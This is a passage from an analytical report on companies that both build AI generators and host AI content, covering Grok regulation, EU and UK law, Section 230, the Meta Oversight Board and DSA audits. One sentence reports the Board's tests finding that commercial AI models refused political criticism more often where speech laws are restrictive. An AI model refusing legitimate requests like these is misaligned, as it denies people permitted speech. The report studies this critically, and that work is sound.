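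Contributors are more exposed than customers. Some told the CMA they feared a merged company would use their work for AI training or give them worse terms. The end of the merger leaves them with two separate buyers but does not give Adobe's contributors a right to refuse training.

### Deezer, Spotify and YouTube

Deezer, which earns its money from streaming music rather than from a generator, labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In October 2026 it reported receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, but said they accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

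Deezer's rule seems to fit the idea that a company without a generator will be stricter, but it costs Deezer very little, because a subscriber who doesn't hear an AI track will hear something else and pay the same fee. AI music's low share of streams isn't clear evidence that listeners dislike it, since the rule makes the tracks harder to find. The figures also leave out any AI tracks that Deezer's detector misses.

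If Deezer sells its detector to other services, it benefits when they worry about AI music, much as the companies that criticised YouTube's likeness detection benefit when celebrities worry about deepfakes. An outsider should then ask for tests of the detector by someone who doesn't profit from it, including tests of how often it wrongly flags human musicians.

Spotify took a narrower approach in September 2025. It announced measures against voice impersonation and spam, and voluntary credits for AI use, but no general restriction on AI music. A month later it said it would develop AI music products with the major record companies. Those plans give it a reason not to treat all AI music as suspect. But its policy also resembles the neutral approach that Fisher and colleagues recommend, which targets harm regardless of how the content was made.

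YouTube is an exception to this pattern. Its owner, Google, sells generators, yet YouTube has stopped paying for fully AI-made tracks out of subscription revenue. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and the service divides the artists' money in proportion to streams, excluding AI tracks raises the income of every other track by about 2% (100 / 98) and leaves the service's own share unchanged. A streaming company can therefore please record companies at almost no cost, whether or not it owns a generator.

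### Snapchat's rule and its exception

Snapchat is a messaging app with a public feed of short videos called Spotlight. Its owner, Snap, offers AI tools for making and editing content, so it has a reason to welcome what people make with them. But on 31 July 2026 it announced that "wholly AI-generated videos" could no longer appear in Spotlight's recommendations. People can still upload them, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*, but only the creator's followers will see them in the feed. Snap said the rule was already in effect in July, while Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives 2 August as the start date.

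Social Media Today's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI slop* reports that Snap said it wanted to reward "authentic, human-made content" and stop low-quality, repetitive AI videos from spoiling the feed. This is evidence that a company with a generator won't always protect synthetic media, but it isn't very strong, because Snap can replace those videos with others and still show ads beside them.

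The rule also makes an exception for videos that people edit with Snap's own AI tools, which can still appear in recommendations with a label, according to PPC Land's *Snap blocks AI-only videos from Spotlight as contributors climb 120* (2026). Snap may have mentioned its own tools because it can recognise and label their output. An edited video isn't wholly AI-generated, so one edited with another company's tool should be eligible too. But the exception is worth checking, because the rule will favour Snap's tools in practice if its software mistakes edits from rival tools for wholly generated videos.

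A researcher could film several dozen short clips and make two versions of each, applying the same change with Snap's tool and with a rival's. They should post both versions in random order from new accounts with no followers, and record whether each video gets any views from recommendations. View counts are a poor measure because a few videos on any such feed get far more views than the rest. Posting a third, unedited version would show how often Spotlight doesn't recommend ordinary videos from new accounts.

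Snap's other decisions complicate its explanation. In April 2026 it had loosened the quality rules that creators must meet to be paid (Duong, 2026, *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*). For example, a creator's face no longer had to be visible throughout a video. Snap may want more human creators, which would explain both changes, but they don't amount to a general campaign for quality.

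The timing suggests another explanation. Snap acted just as the EU's disclosure rules for AI content took effect, and Search Engine Journal doubts that this was a coincidence. LinkedIn started demoting AI slop in the same week, and YouTube had tightened its payment rules earlier in July. Companies with different stakes were taking similar steps, which suggests a shared cause, such as the new law or viewers' annoyance with slop. The EU rules require disclosure, though, and Snap went further by cutting reach.

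### How much a handful of cases can show

Shutterstock, Getty and Snap all offer AI generators and restrict other people's AI content, so owning a generator does not always lead to lenient rules.

These comparisons are much weaker support for a new explanation. Adobe may accept AI images because it mainly sells creative software, whereas Shutterstock and Getty mainly sell pictures, but many other differences between the companies would fit equally well. If a coin toss decided whether each company had some yes-or-no feature, there would be a 25% chance that the feature separated Adobe from the other two (two of the eight possible outcomes). Someone who considered 20 unrelated features would find about five that seemed to predict which companies accept AI images.

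The remedy is to state the prediction first and then look at more companies. With three companies that have the stake and three that don't, stake and rule would match perfectly by chance once in 20 times. With four of each, the odds would be one in 70. Gao and colleagues' survey of 40 platforms, 17 of which offered AI tools, is large enough for such a test. One researcher could grade how strict each platform's rules are without knowing which platforms own a generator, while another records ownership. Large companies are more likely to have both a generator and a detailed rulebook, so the test would have to compare platforms of similar size.

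Following the same company over time avoids some of this difficulty, because its size and audience change less than its products do. Getty's ban came before its generator and stayed afterwards, and that sequence is more informative than the contrast between Getty and Adobe. The most useful cases would be companies that buy or close a generator while similar companies do not. Researchers would need dated copies of the company's rules from before and after the change, and a record of what it accepted and removed in both periods.

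## Finding out what regulators can examine and compel

Outside researchers can compare dated copies of a company's rules, but they usually depend on the company's goodwill or a leak to learn how it applied them. A regulator can demand the records, but its powers may cover only part of a company that both generates and hosts synthetic media, because many laws deal with only one of those activities. Grok is a clear example, since people could use it both on X and in a separate app.

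### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not all of Grok

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other, such as X. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that an AI image shared by a user on such a service counts as user content and falls under the same rules as a photograph.

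The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it can't generate pornography. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that even when a chatbot is covered, the images it makes without searching the internet generally aren't, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. The company has to keep children from accessing pornographic images, but this doesn't protect the person in the picture. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site, but the fine was for weak age checks.

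Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody else sees the altered version, so the ICO can examine its use from the training of the model to the finished picture.

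| What happens | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account posts an illegal image of a real person on X | Can investigate X | Can investigate X and xAI |
| Somebody makes the same image privately in the standalone app | Cannot investigate its creation | Can investigate xAI |
| The standalone app shows pornography to children | Can investigate xAI's age checks | Only if personal data is involved |

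After 14 January, the company's limits were loosest in the app and on the website, where Ofcom had the least power. This doesn't prove that the company was exploiting the gap in Ofcom's powers, since private images also attract less bad publicity and the company set its limits before Ofcom explained where those powers ended. But an outsider who checks only the regulated part of a dual-role company may get too favourable an impression of the whole.

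### Ofcom's case from January to October

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 14 January X introduced its limits on Grok's account. On 15 January Ofcom (2026) called X's changes "a welcome development" but continued the case to find out what had gone wrong.

Under the Act, X must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and must update that assessment before making a significant change to the service. Adding Grok's editing tools on 29 December was arguably such a change. Ofcom can require X to hand over any assessment from before that date, which could provide unusually direct evidence of whether the company met this duty. An assessment could also help show whether leaders had weighed the danger, which the public evidence leaves open.

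Ofcom also ran its own tests. On 17 February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This method doesn't rely on the company's description of its own safeguards. But the audit took place in February and March, after X had restricted Grok, so Ofcom still needs X's records to examine the service as it was in December.

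In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review hate and terrorist content faster. Ofcom treats this as separate from its Grok probe, so the promise doesn't resolve that probe (Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the Grok case. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could still open age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then stopped examining whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content. It made no finding on this but kept the right to return to it.

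Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X because it expected a smaller case to move faster. It set aside duties concerning what children see on X, but sexual images *of* children are illegal content and remain part of the case. The pornography problem also had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Because of the narrower scope, outsiders will not learn from the case whether X properly assessed the risks to its young users.

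The case was still open after the October update, with no provisional decision, and Ofcom hoped to publish another update by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. If only X's 2025 advertising sales of $1.8 billion counted as qualifying revenue, the maximum fine would be $180 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

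### What X left out of its risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the largest platforms a similar duty. Each year they must write a systemic risk assessment, which identifies serious risks from the design and use of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on the risks before they launch it, even if the yearly assessment isn't due yet.

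X has published three of these reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle reports that none of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", but stated that X was managing the risk and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item".

The rating seems to describe the risk that remained after X applied its controls. That makes it more reasonable than it sounds, provided the controls suit the risk. X matched uploads against known abuse images, which might have justified a low rating for old images but could not detect new ones made by a generator on the same service.

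X could argue that Grok belonged to another company and was outside the scope of its report. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and found that Grok comes in three variants, each of which is either part of X or one of its "related systems", which the DSA also covers. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for Grok's account on X and weakest for the separate app. SpaceX's prospectus also puts Grok and X in one business segment, which makes it much harder for X to defend leaving Grok out of its next report. The prospectus dates from after the merger with SpaceX, so it doesn't prove how X's managers saw Grok when they wrote the earlier reports.

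A company that assesses itself also chooses what to include. It can write a detailed report on nine products and leave out the tenth, and readers will find nothing false in it. The DSA also requires an outside audit of these companies, but an auditor who accepts the company's list of products can miss the tenth product too.

Because the reports are public, anyone can check for such gaps by listing every feature the company announced on its service during the year and searching the report for each one. For a dual-role company, the list should include the generator and every place where users can reach it. If the company promotes a feature to investors but leaves it out of its risk report, it should explain why.

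A report can include a risk without assessing it adequately. Meta's reports covered scam advertising, but not thoroughly enough in the European Commission's preliminary view. These gaps are harder to spot than X's omission, which anyone can find by searching for the word "Grok", because the reader needs to know how scammers work. In October, Ofcom opened its own case on whether Meta had met its duties to assess illegal content and risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)).

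### The Commission's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X must also write a special risk report on Grok's functions and submit it to the Commission. This order closes the gap in scope, but X still chooses the evidence and writes the conclusions.

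At the same time, the Commission extended a case it had opened in December 2023 to cover Grok's role in recommending posts. The Commission can impose measures before a final decision if X does not change enough, or it can accept binding commitments from the company.

The case seems to be undecided. Vergnolle still treated its outcome as unknown on 3 December. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That plan presumably concerns other breaches, because X would not need to reverse a violation that the Commission has not yet found.

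### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The DSA can reach Grok inside X because X is a very large platform, but, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out, it can't reach a small nudification app with its own website. To cover these apps, the EU added a ban to its AI Act, the general law on AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)).

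The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), forbids companies to offer an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A similar ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these rules in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make such material.
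- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Most nudification apps fall under the first rule. The second could apply to a general generator such as Grok, and it puts the duty on the company that can prevent the image from being made. Suitable safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and acting on reports of misuse. A single failure isn't a breach, because the result has to be reproducible. An outsider can test for this by repeating the same request from several accounts.

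The ban on intimate images without consent covers only pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, not other partial nudity. Because Grok typically refused to make nude images, the ban would not cover much of the material labelled "sexualised" in the two counts. The separate rule on children uses an older definition, based on sexually explicit conduct and sexual organs, so it might not cover a picture of a child in a bikini either.

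The ban also covers people who use a system for the forbidden purpose. But the AI Act calls users "deployers", a term that excludes people acting privately, so criminal law has to deal with a pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo. In England and Wales, creating or requesting such an image has been an offence since 6 February. South Korea goes further by punishing people who watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison (Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*).

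The UK has since acted against the tools as well. In October the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on new offences of making or supplying them. These offences fill part of the gap that Ofcom described in February, although they are easier to apply to a dedicated nudification app than to a general chatbot.

On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned the research. A first-day count is too early to show whether the law works, and repeating it every month would be more useful.

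The Commission has sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such tools from spreading. That may be more effective than pursuing the sites one by one, because an anonymous operator can ignore a European regulator more easily than an app store or advertising seller with offices and income in the EU.

### Who has to mark or label AI content

The AI Act also divides the work of labelling between the companies that provide generators and the organisations that use them. Under Article 50, providers must mark their generators' output in a form that software can read. Providers of new systems have had to do this since 2 August 2026. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes got no extension and have had to disclose the deepfakes since August (AKOS,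 *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

Neither duty applies to a company just because it hosts the content. Someone who posts a realistic AI video for fun doesn't have to disclose it under the Act, for the same reason that the nudification ban doesn't apply to private users. The viewer may then depend on a platform to read the generator's mark, but Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do this. The DSA lists clear labels on deepfakes among the steps a very large platform can take to reduce its risks, but the platform can argue that other steps are enough.

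A company with both roles must therefore mark what its generator makes but may have more freedom over what it shows its users. It could fully meet the marking duty and still put the label three clicks away. Article 50 requires marks to be "interoperable" as far as that is technically feasible. If regulators enforce this, it should reduce mismatches like the one between Meta AI's tag and LinkedIn's software.

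AB 853, which California enacted in October 2025, places duties directly on hosts. From 2027, large platforms must check for standard provenance metadata, tell users when they find it and, where feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. Indicator's existing audits would be one way to test compliance.

The new rules and the older ones compare as follows:

| Law | Duty on the generator's maker | Duty on the host | Applies from | Maximum fine |
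|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Depends on sharing, search or pornography | Assess and reduce risks, remove illegal content | March 2025 for illegal content | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| EU DSA | Only through a covered platform | Assess and reduce risks | August 2023 for X | 6% of turnover |
| EU nudification ban | Don't offer the tool without safeguards | None as a host | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
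| EU marking rule | Mark all output | None as a host | 2 August or 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies wherever the table gives two.

### Removal and immunity in the United States

The Take It Down Act, the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, concerns publication. Since 19 May 2025 it has been a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to give victims a way to request removal, take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

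The law is poorly suited to a company that controls the generator. It requires X to delete a picture after the victim has found it, but doesn't require the company to stop Grok from making another. The duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover a slightly different version. The removal rules apply to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, so they may not cover a private image in a separate app. As in the EU, a picture of someone in a bikini generally doesn't qualify as intimate.

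Lawsuits can reach further than the Take It Down Act unless Section 230 blocks them. Under this 1996 law, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The definition of a content provider includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A host that displays a user's photograph therefore has a strong defence. The defence is weaker for a company whose model drew the picture, because the company at least partly created it.

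The company's best reply is that Grok is a tool, like a photo editor, and that the user who typed the request is the real author and is responsible for the result. X's safety team took much the same position in January. Courts have often asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied this test to Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site lost its immunity for questions that required users to state discriminatory preferences, but kept it for an open comment box.

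Grok's edits look more like the required questions than the open box. The uploaded photo was lawful, and the model removed the clothes. If a user had uploaded a finished fake and asked Grok only to brighten it, the company would have a much better defence. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though not in a ruling, that Section 230 does not protect content an AI system generates.

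The current lawsuits would test the Section 230 defence in different ways. The Tennessee teenagers and the woman in Wyoming complain about pictures that Grok allegedly made of them, so the main question is what the model contributed. Virginia also accuses the companies of misleading the public about the January limits. Section 230 is little help against that claim, because a company's statements about its own product are its own speech. Santa Clara County's case against Meta is harder to classify. An advertiser wrote the scam and Meta's tools allegedly improved it, so a court may need to decide whether the advertiser or the tools supplied the false promise.

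A company that lost immunity would be liable only if the plaintiffs proved it had broken some other law, and it could still raise other defences, including free speech.

### Slow cases and American pressure

Grok's account flooded X with images within days, but the two European cases were unresolved more than nine months later. The Commission's case on Meta's scam ads, opened in April 2024, took 32 months to reach preliminary findings. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in September 2028. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, but such a timetable would do little to deter a company that expects to profit from a feature for a few months.

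Ofcom defends the delay by arguing that a fair process makes a decision more likely to survive a challenge. It must let X reply to provisional findings before it reaches a final decision. An investigation can also have an effect before it ends. X fixed its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the problem, which is clear evidence that Ofcom influenced it. X also tightened its rules two days after Ofcom opened its case, but Ofcom's influence on that change is less clear because Malaysia, Indonesia and much of the press were pressing X at the same time.

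Vergnolle adds that the US government is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the DSA less strictly. If the Commission ends the Grok case without a penalty and doesn't publish its full reasons, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the evidence or the pressure decided the outcome. The pressure has not stopped enforcement entirely, since the Commission announced its findings against Meta on the day Vergnolle's article appeared.

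Officials may use information gathered in a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse, according to the preamble of the law that created the nudification ban. If the Commission obtains X's records of the December launch under the DSA, the officials responsible for the new ban may have to request them again. The rule protects companies from having evidence reused for a purpose they weren't told about, but it also makes it harder to investigate a company's generator and host together when they come under different laws.

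### The risk of suppressing lawful speech

Heavy penalties can make companies refuse lawful requests. In the threshold model, with revenue and removal cost still set at a made-up 1 each, the company's threshold matched society's 20% when a missed violation cost it 9. If the law raises that cost to 19, the threshold falls to 10% (2 / 20), and the company blocks pictures that are very probably harmless.

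The Take It Down Act adds to this effect by protecting platforms that remove something in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This reduces *f*, the cost of a wrong removal. With *v* = 1 and *c* = 4, cutting *f* from 1 to 0 lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%. A politician could try to remove an embarrassing but genuine picture with a false request, and the platform would have only 48 hours to investigate.

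The EU's ban contains more protection for speech. It excludes cartoons and other unrealistic depictions of a body, allows images made with consent, and requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. The drafters also protected speech by leaving out most images of people in swimwear or underwear, so people whose photos Grok altered in that way have to rely on other laws.

Blocking an entire service would affect far more speech than any filter on a generator. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking orders and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression. Blocking X would also cut off news and political argument that have nothing to do with Grok. Owning a large host can therefore protect a company's generator from the toughest penalty, even if nobody combined the two for that reason.

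### Whether Europe needed another rule

Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna [gap] in the law". Both make good arguments, but about different parts of the problem.

The DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk from Grok on its platform. If X faced no consequences for leaving Grok out of three reports, another obligation won't help much. Vergnolle also calls this an easy test for regulators, because there is little doubt that child abuse images are illegal. That is true of the worst images, but the estimate of 23,000 that she cites includes some of children in swimwear, which may not all be illegal.

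McNamara is right about standalone apps. The DSA mainly addresses how such content spreads on platforms, as AlgorithmWatch explains in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, but someone can use a picture to threaten a person without it ever reaching a platform. Unlike the DSA, a rule for generators applies before the picture exists. It would also have covered Grok's app after January, at least for nude images.

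## Choosing and paying outside reviewers

A company can often dismiss its outside reviewers or stop paying them, which it can't do to a regulator. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. Very large platforms choose and pay the auditors who check them under the DSA. Evidence from pollution control and bond ratings suggests that arrangements like these make reviewers more lenient, and that better ones are possible.

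### Who pays the Oversight Board

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. Meta announced a first contribution of $130 million in 2019, and the Board later reported that Meta had committed another $150 million. Meta can't take this money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board, so an unwelcome ruling doesn't endanger the Board's current budget. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). The yearly minimum is about 0.015% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

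The trust can't protect money that Meta has yet to pay in. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had told members that it might stop paying altogether after that, and it was referring fewer cases to them. On 28 May Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, announced additional money to keep it running through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. The announcement included no amount and no commitment for later years.

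This uncertainty hasn't made the Board noticeably gentler, since it severely criticised Meta's rules on AI content in March and September 2026. But outsiders can't know which cases it would have taken with a secure budget. Meta may also find harsh criticism easy to tolerate because it can reject most of the Board's advice.

### What the Board can order

Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also reply publicly within 60 days when the Board recommends a change to its rules or systems, but it can refuse to make the change. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a Board decision from March 2026, illustrates how little a binding ruling can achieve by itself.

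In June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. Six users made nine reports about it, but Meta's software never passed them to a human reviewer. The software sent the video to outside fact-checkers, but they had too much other material and never rated it. One of the users appealed to the Board. On 10 March 2026, 268 days after the post appeared, the Board ruled that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label.

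By then the post the Board had ordered labeled was gone. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta had investigated and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video. The Board's questions therefore had more effect than its order. They also revealed that Meta could have found the abuse without help and that the page had been eligible to earn money on Facebook.

The Board added seven recommendations. Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, describes Meta's reply of 8 May:

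| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write separate rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Look for dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners | Says it already does this |
| Show users the C2PA record wherever one exists | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detectors for AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Add C2PA records and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
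| Use "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Meta did not commit to adopting any of the seven recommendations in full. It had partly implemented three (43%), or four (57%) if its claim about misinformation counts. Mansour, another co-chair of the Board, says Meta has implemented 75% of all recommendations since 2021 "in full or in part". That figure counts small steps the same as full adoption, so the share adopted in full would be more informative. Mansour also says that a few recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

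### Rulings on AI content, and the limit at the generator

The Board had criticized Meta's rules on AI content before. In July 2024 it reviewed two pornographic fakes of famous women and found the rules on such images unclear (GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Faults Rules on Sexually Explicit AI-Generated Images*). In June 2025 it called Meta's handling of manipulated media "incoherent", according to Tech Edition's *Meta slammed by Oversight Board for ‘incoherent’ handling of AI-manipulated content*.

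On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine more recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The councillor's case took about ten months from post to ruling (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). The video made her appear to excuse rape by refugees. She reported it herself, but no human at Meta reviewed it, even after she appealed.

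Most of the Board's members considered the video hate speech against refugees. A minority thought it attacked a politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. The majority also asked for heavier penalties and more measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content. Meta announced in December that Instagram will stop recommending undisclosed realistic AI posts, which partly meets that request, though new labelling laws in the EU and California may explain the change just as well as the Board's request does.

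The Board has much less power over Meta's AI tools than over posts. Its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) describe its purpose as deciding on important pieces of content and advising on Meta's content policies. The appeals process covers content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to the Oversight Board's *Data Policy* (2026). If somebody makes a fake with Meta AI and posts it on Instagram, the Board can order Meta to remove the post. These provisions don't let it order Meta to make the generator refuse the next request, or hear an appeal about a picture that stays in a private chat. It can only recommend changes to the generator, as it did with the watermarks.

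The Board has also studied AI models outside its formal cases. In July 2026 it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism that involved places with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of those that involved places with stronger protection for free expression (EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*). The research is useful, but it doesn't oblige the providers to act.

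If X had had a board with the same powers in January 2026, the board could have ordered the removal of individual pictures while Grok's account was posting about half a million a day. To stop Grok from generating them, the board would have needed authority over the generator and a way to rule within hours.

### What auditors found under the DSA

The DSA gives auditors a broader subject than single posts. Article 37 requires every very large platform and search engine to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The auditor checks the company against the law's duties, including those on systemic risk. Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

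In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 21 platforms received an overall opinion of "negative" (Gjorgjiev, 2026). But according to KPMG (2026), which is one of the auditors, only 6% of the individual conclusions were negative, down from 11% the year before. Both figures can be true because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a report had 60 conclusions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative, it would have a 98% chance of containing at least one negative conclusion (1 − 0.94⁶⁰).

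An auditor can give a negative opinion without finding a breach. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accountancy firm BDO gave X a negative opinion because it had not been able to test ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating. Without those ten, BDO wrote, the overall conclusion would have been "positive with comments". The untested provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

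X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, had reached conclusions on those duties, although the Commission was already investigating them. Albert found that FTI was the only first-round auditor to judge that a platform had not met them. FTI criticised X for gaps in assessing how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected risk. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not provide that assessment.

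X did not adopt FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert adds that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

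X's reasons for changing auditors are uncertain. The DSA allows a change, and some EU rules on financial audits require one from time to time so that auditors don't get too close to their clients. But only two of the 19 companies with two rounds of reports changed auditors, and X was the one with the most critical report. Even if X had an innocent reason, other auditors could reasonably conclude that they would lose clients by writing critical reports.

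No auditor is known to have found a problem with a platform's own generator. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports and describes no such finding. BDO's audit year ended on 30 June 2025, six months before X launched Grok's editing tools. BDO also gave no opinion on the risk assessments in which X failed to mention Grok. The next audit year includes the launch, but the Commission has since opened its Grok case on the same duties. An auditor who follows the industry group's advice would therefore leave those duties out again.

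In at least three first-round audits, including Google Search's, auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch. Such policies could cover an AI generator, but the auditors did not say that any particular feature should have had an assessment.

The companies also have a large say in the standard they must meet. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the EU's audit rules base the audit criteria on the platform's internal benchmarks. An auditor can comment on a weak benchmark but can't replace it. So a platform that aims to review its generator once a year could pass by doing that, even if the model changes every month.

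### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the regulator.

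The system's formal safeguards were sensible. Auditors needed relevant qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

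The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within weeks.
- In the second year they paid more for accuracy: 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

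The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, which allowed a direct comparison between the auditors' reports and the factories' actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for fine particles from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a false figure makes the factory appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that the factory was within the limit in about 29% of readings.

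The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme does not fully explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, emissions were also lower at factories in the new system than in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, so its size depends on a few very dirty factories in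 the comparison group.

### Which part of the remedy worked

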